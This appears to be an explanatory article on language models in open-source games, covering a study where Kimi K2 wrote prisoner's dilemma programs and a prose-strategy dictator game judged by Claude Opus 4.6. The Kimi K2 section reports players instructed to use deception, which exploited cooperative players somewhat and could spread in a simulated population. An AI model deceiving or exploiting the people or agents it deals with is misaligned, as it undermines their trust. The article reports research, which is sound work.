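Early tournaments between human-written programs were not encouraging. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best programs in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models, AI systems that can read and write both code and prose, have since made it easier to analyse an opponent's program.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models could predict what a program would do. They used 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when they removed comments and revealing names from the programs, and 84 per cent of the time when they replaced every name with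 a meaningless string.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages. At each stage, the model wrote a program for each player, and the two programs received each other's code and played ten rounds of the dilemma. Before writing a new program, the model could see the opponent's previous one and the results so far. Some players had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times.

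The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents, although they and the plain maximisers both exploited the cooperative players to some extent. In a simulated population where more successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could establish itself. In a second game, where players collected coins on a grid, the plain maximisers took over.

This doesn't show that reading code made the players cooperate. Their programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many turned into versions of tit for tat, which responds to past moves and doesn't need to read code. A single round would be a better test, because the programs would have no past moves to respond to.

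Glass removed the code altogether. He wrote nine strategies in ordinary prose and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, decide what each would do after reading the other player's strategy. One player has 60 units and either splits them equally or takes them all. The players then swap roles. Each additional unit is worth less to a player than the one before, so sharing costs the giver 0.68 in utility and gives the other player 3.43. Over both roles, this makes a prisoner's dilemma:

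| | Column shares | Column takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.54 |
| **Row takes** | 7.54, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

Every strategy played every other and a copy of itself. The most successful was Mirror, which shares with another player if and only if that player would share with it. The model's decisions gave Mirror a total of about 59.1, compared with 48.1 for an always-share strategy and 40.4 for an always-take strategy. Only the always-share strategy gave anything to the always-take one. These results depend on which strategies Glass included, since a player who always takes would do best among players who always share.

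Mirror is the prose version of the program that simulates its opponent before moving. Glass notes that when Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking, and no finite chain of reasoning decides between the two outcomes. Two programs with this rule would run forever. Given the two texts, the language model output the answer that Mirror would share, although the rule doesn't favour sharing over taking.
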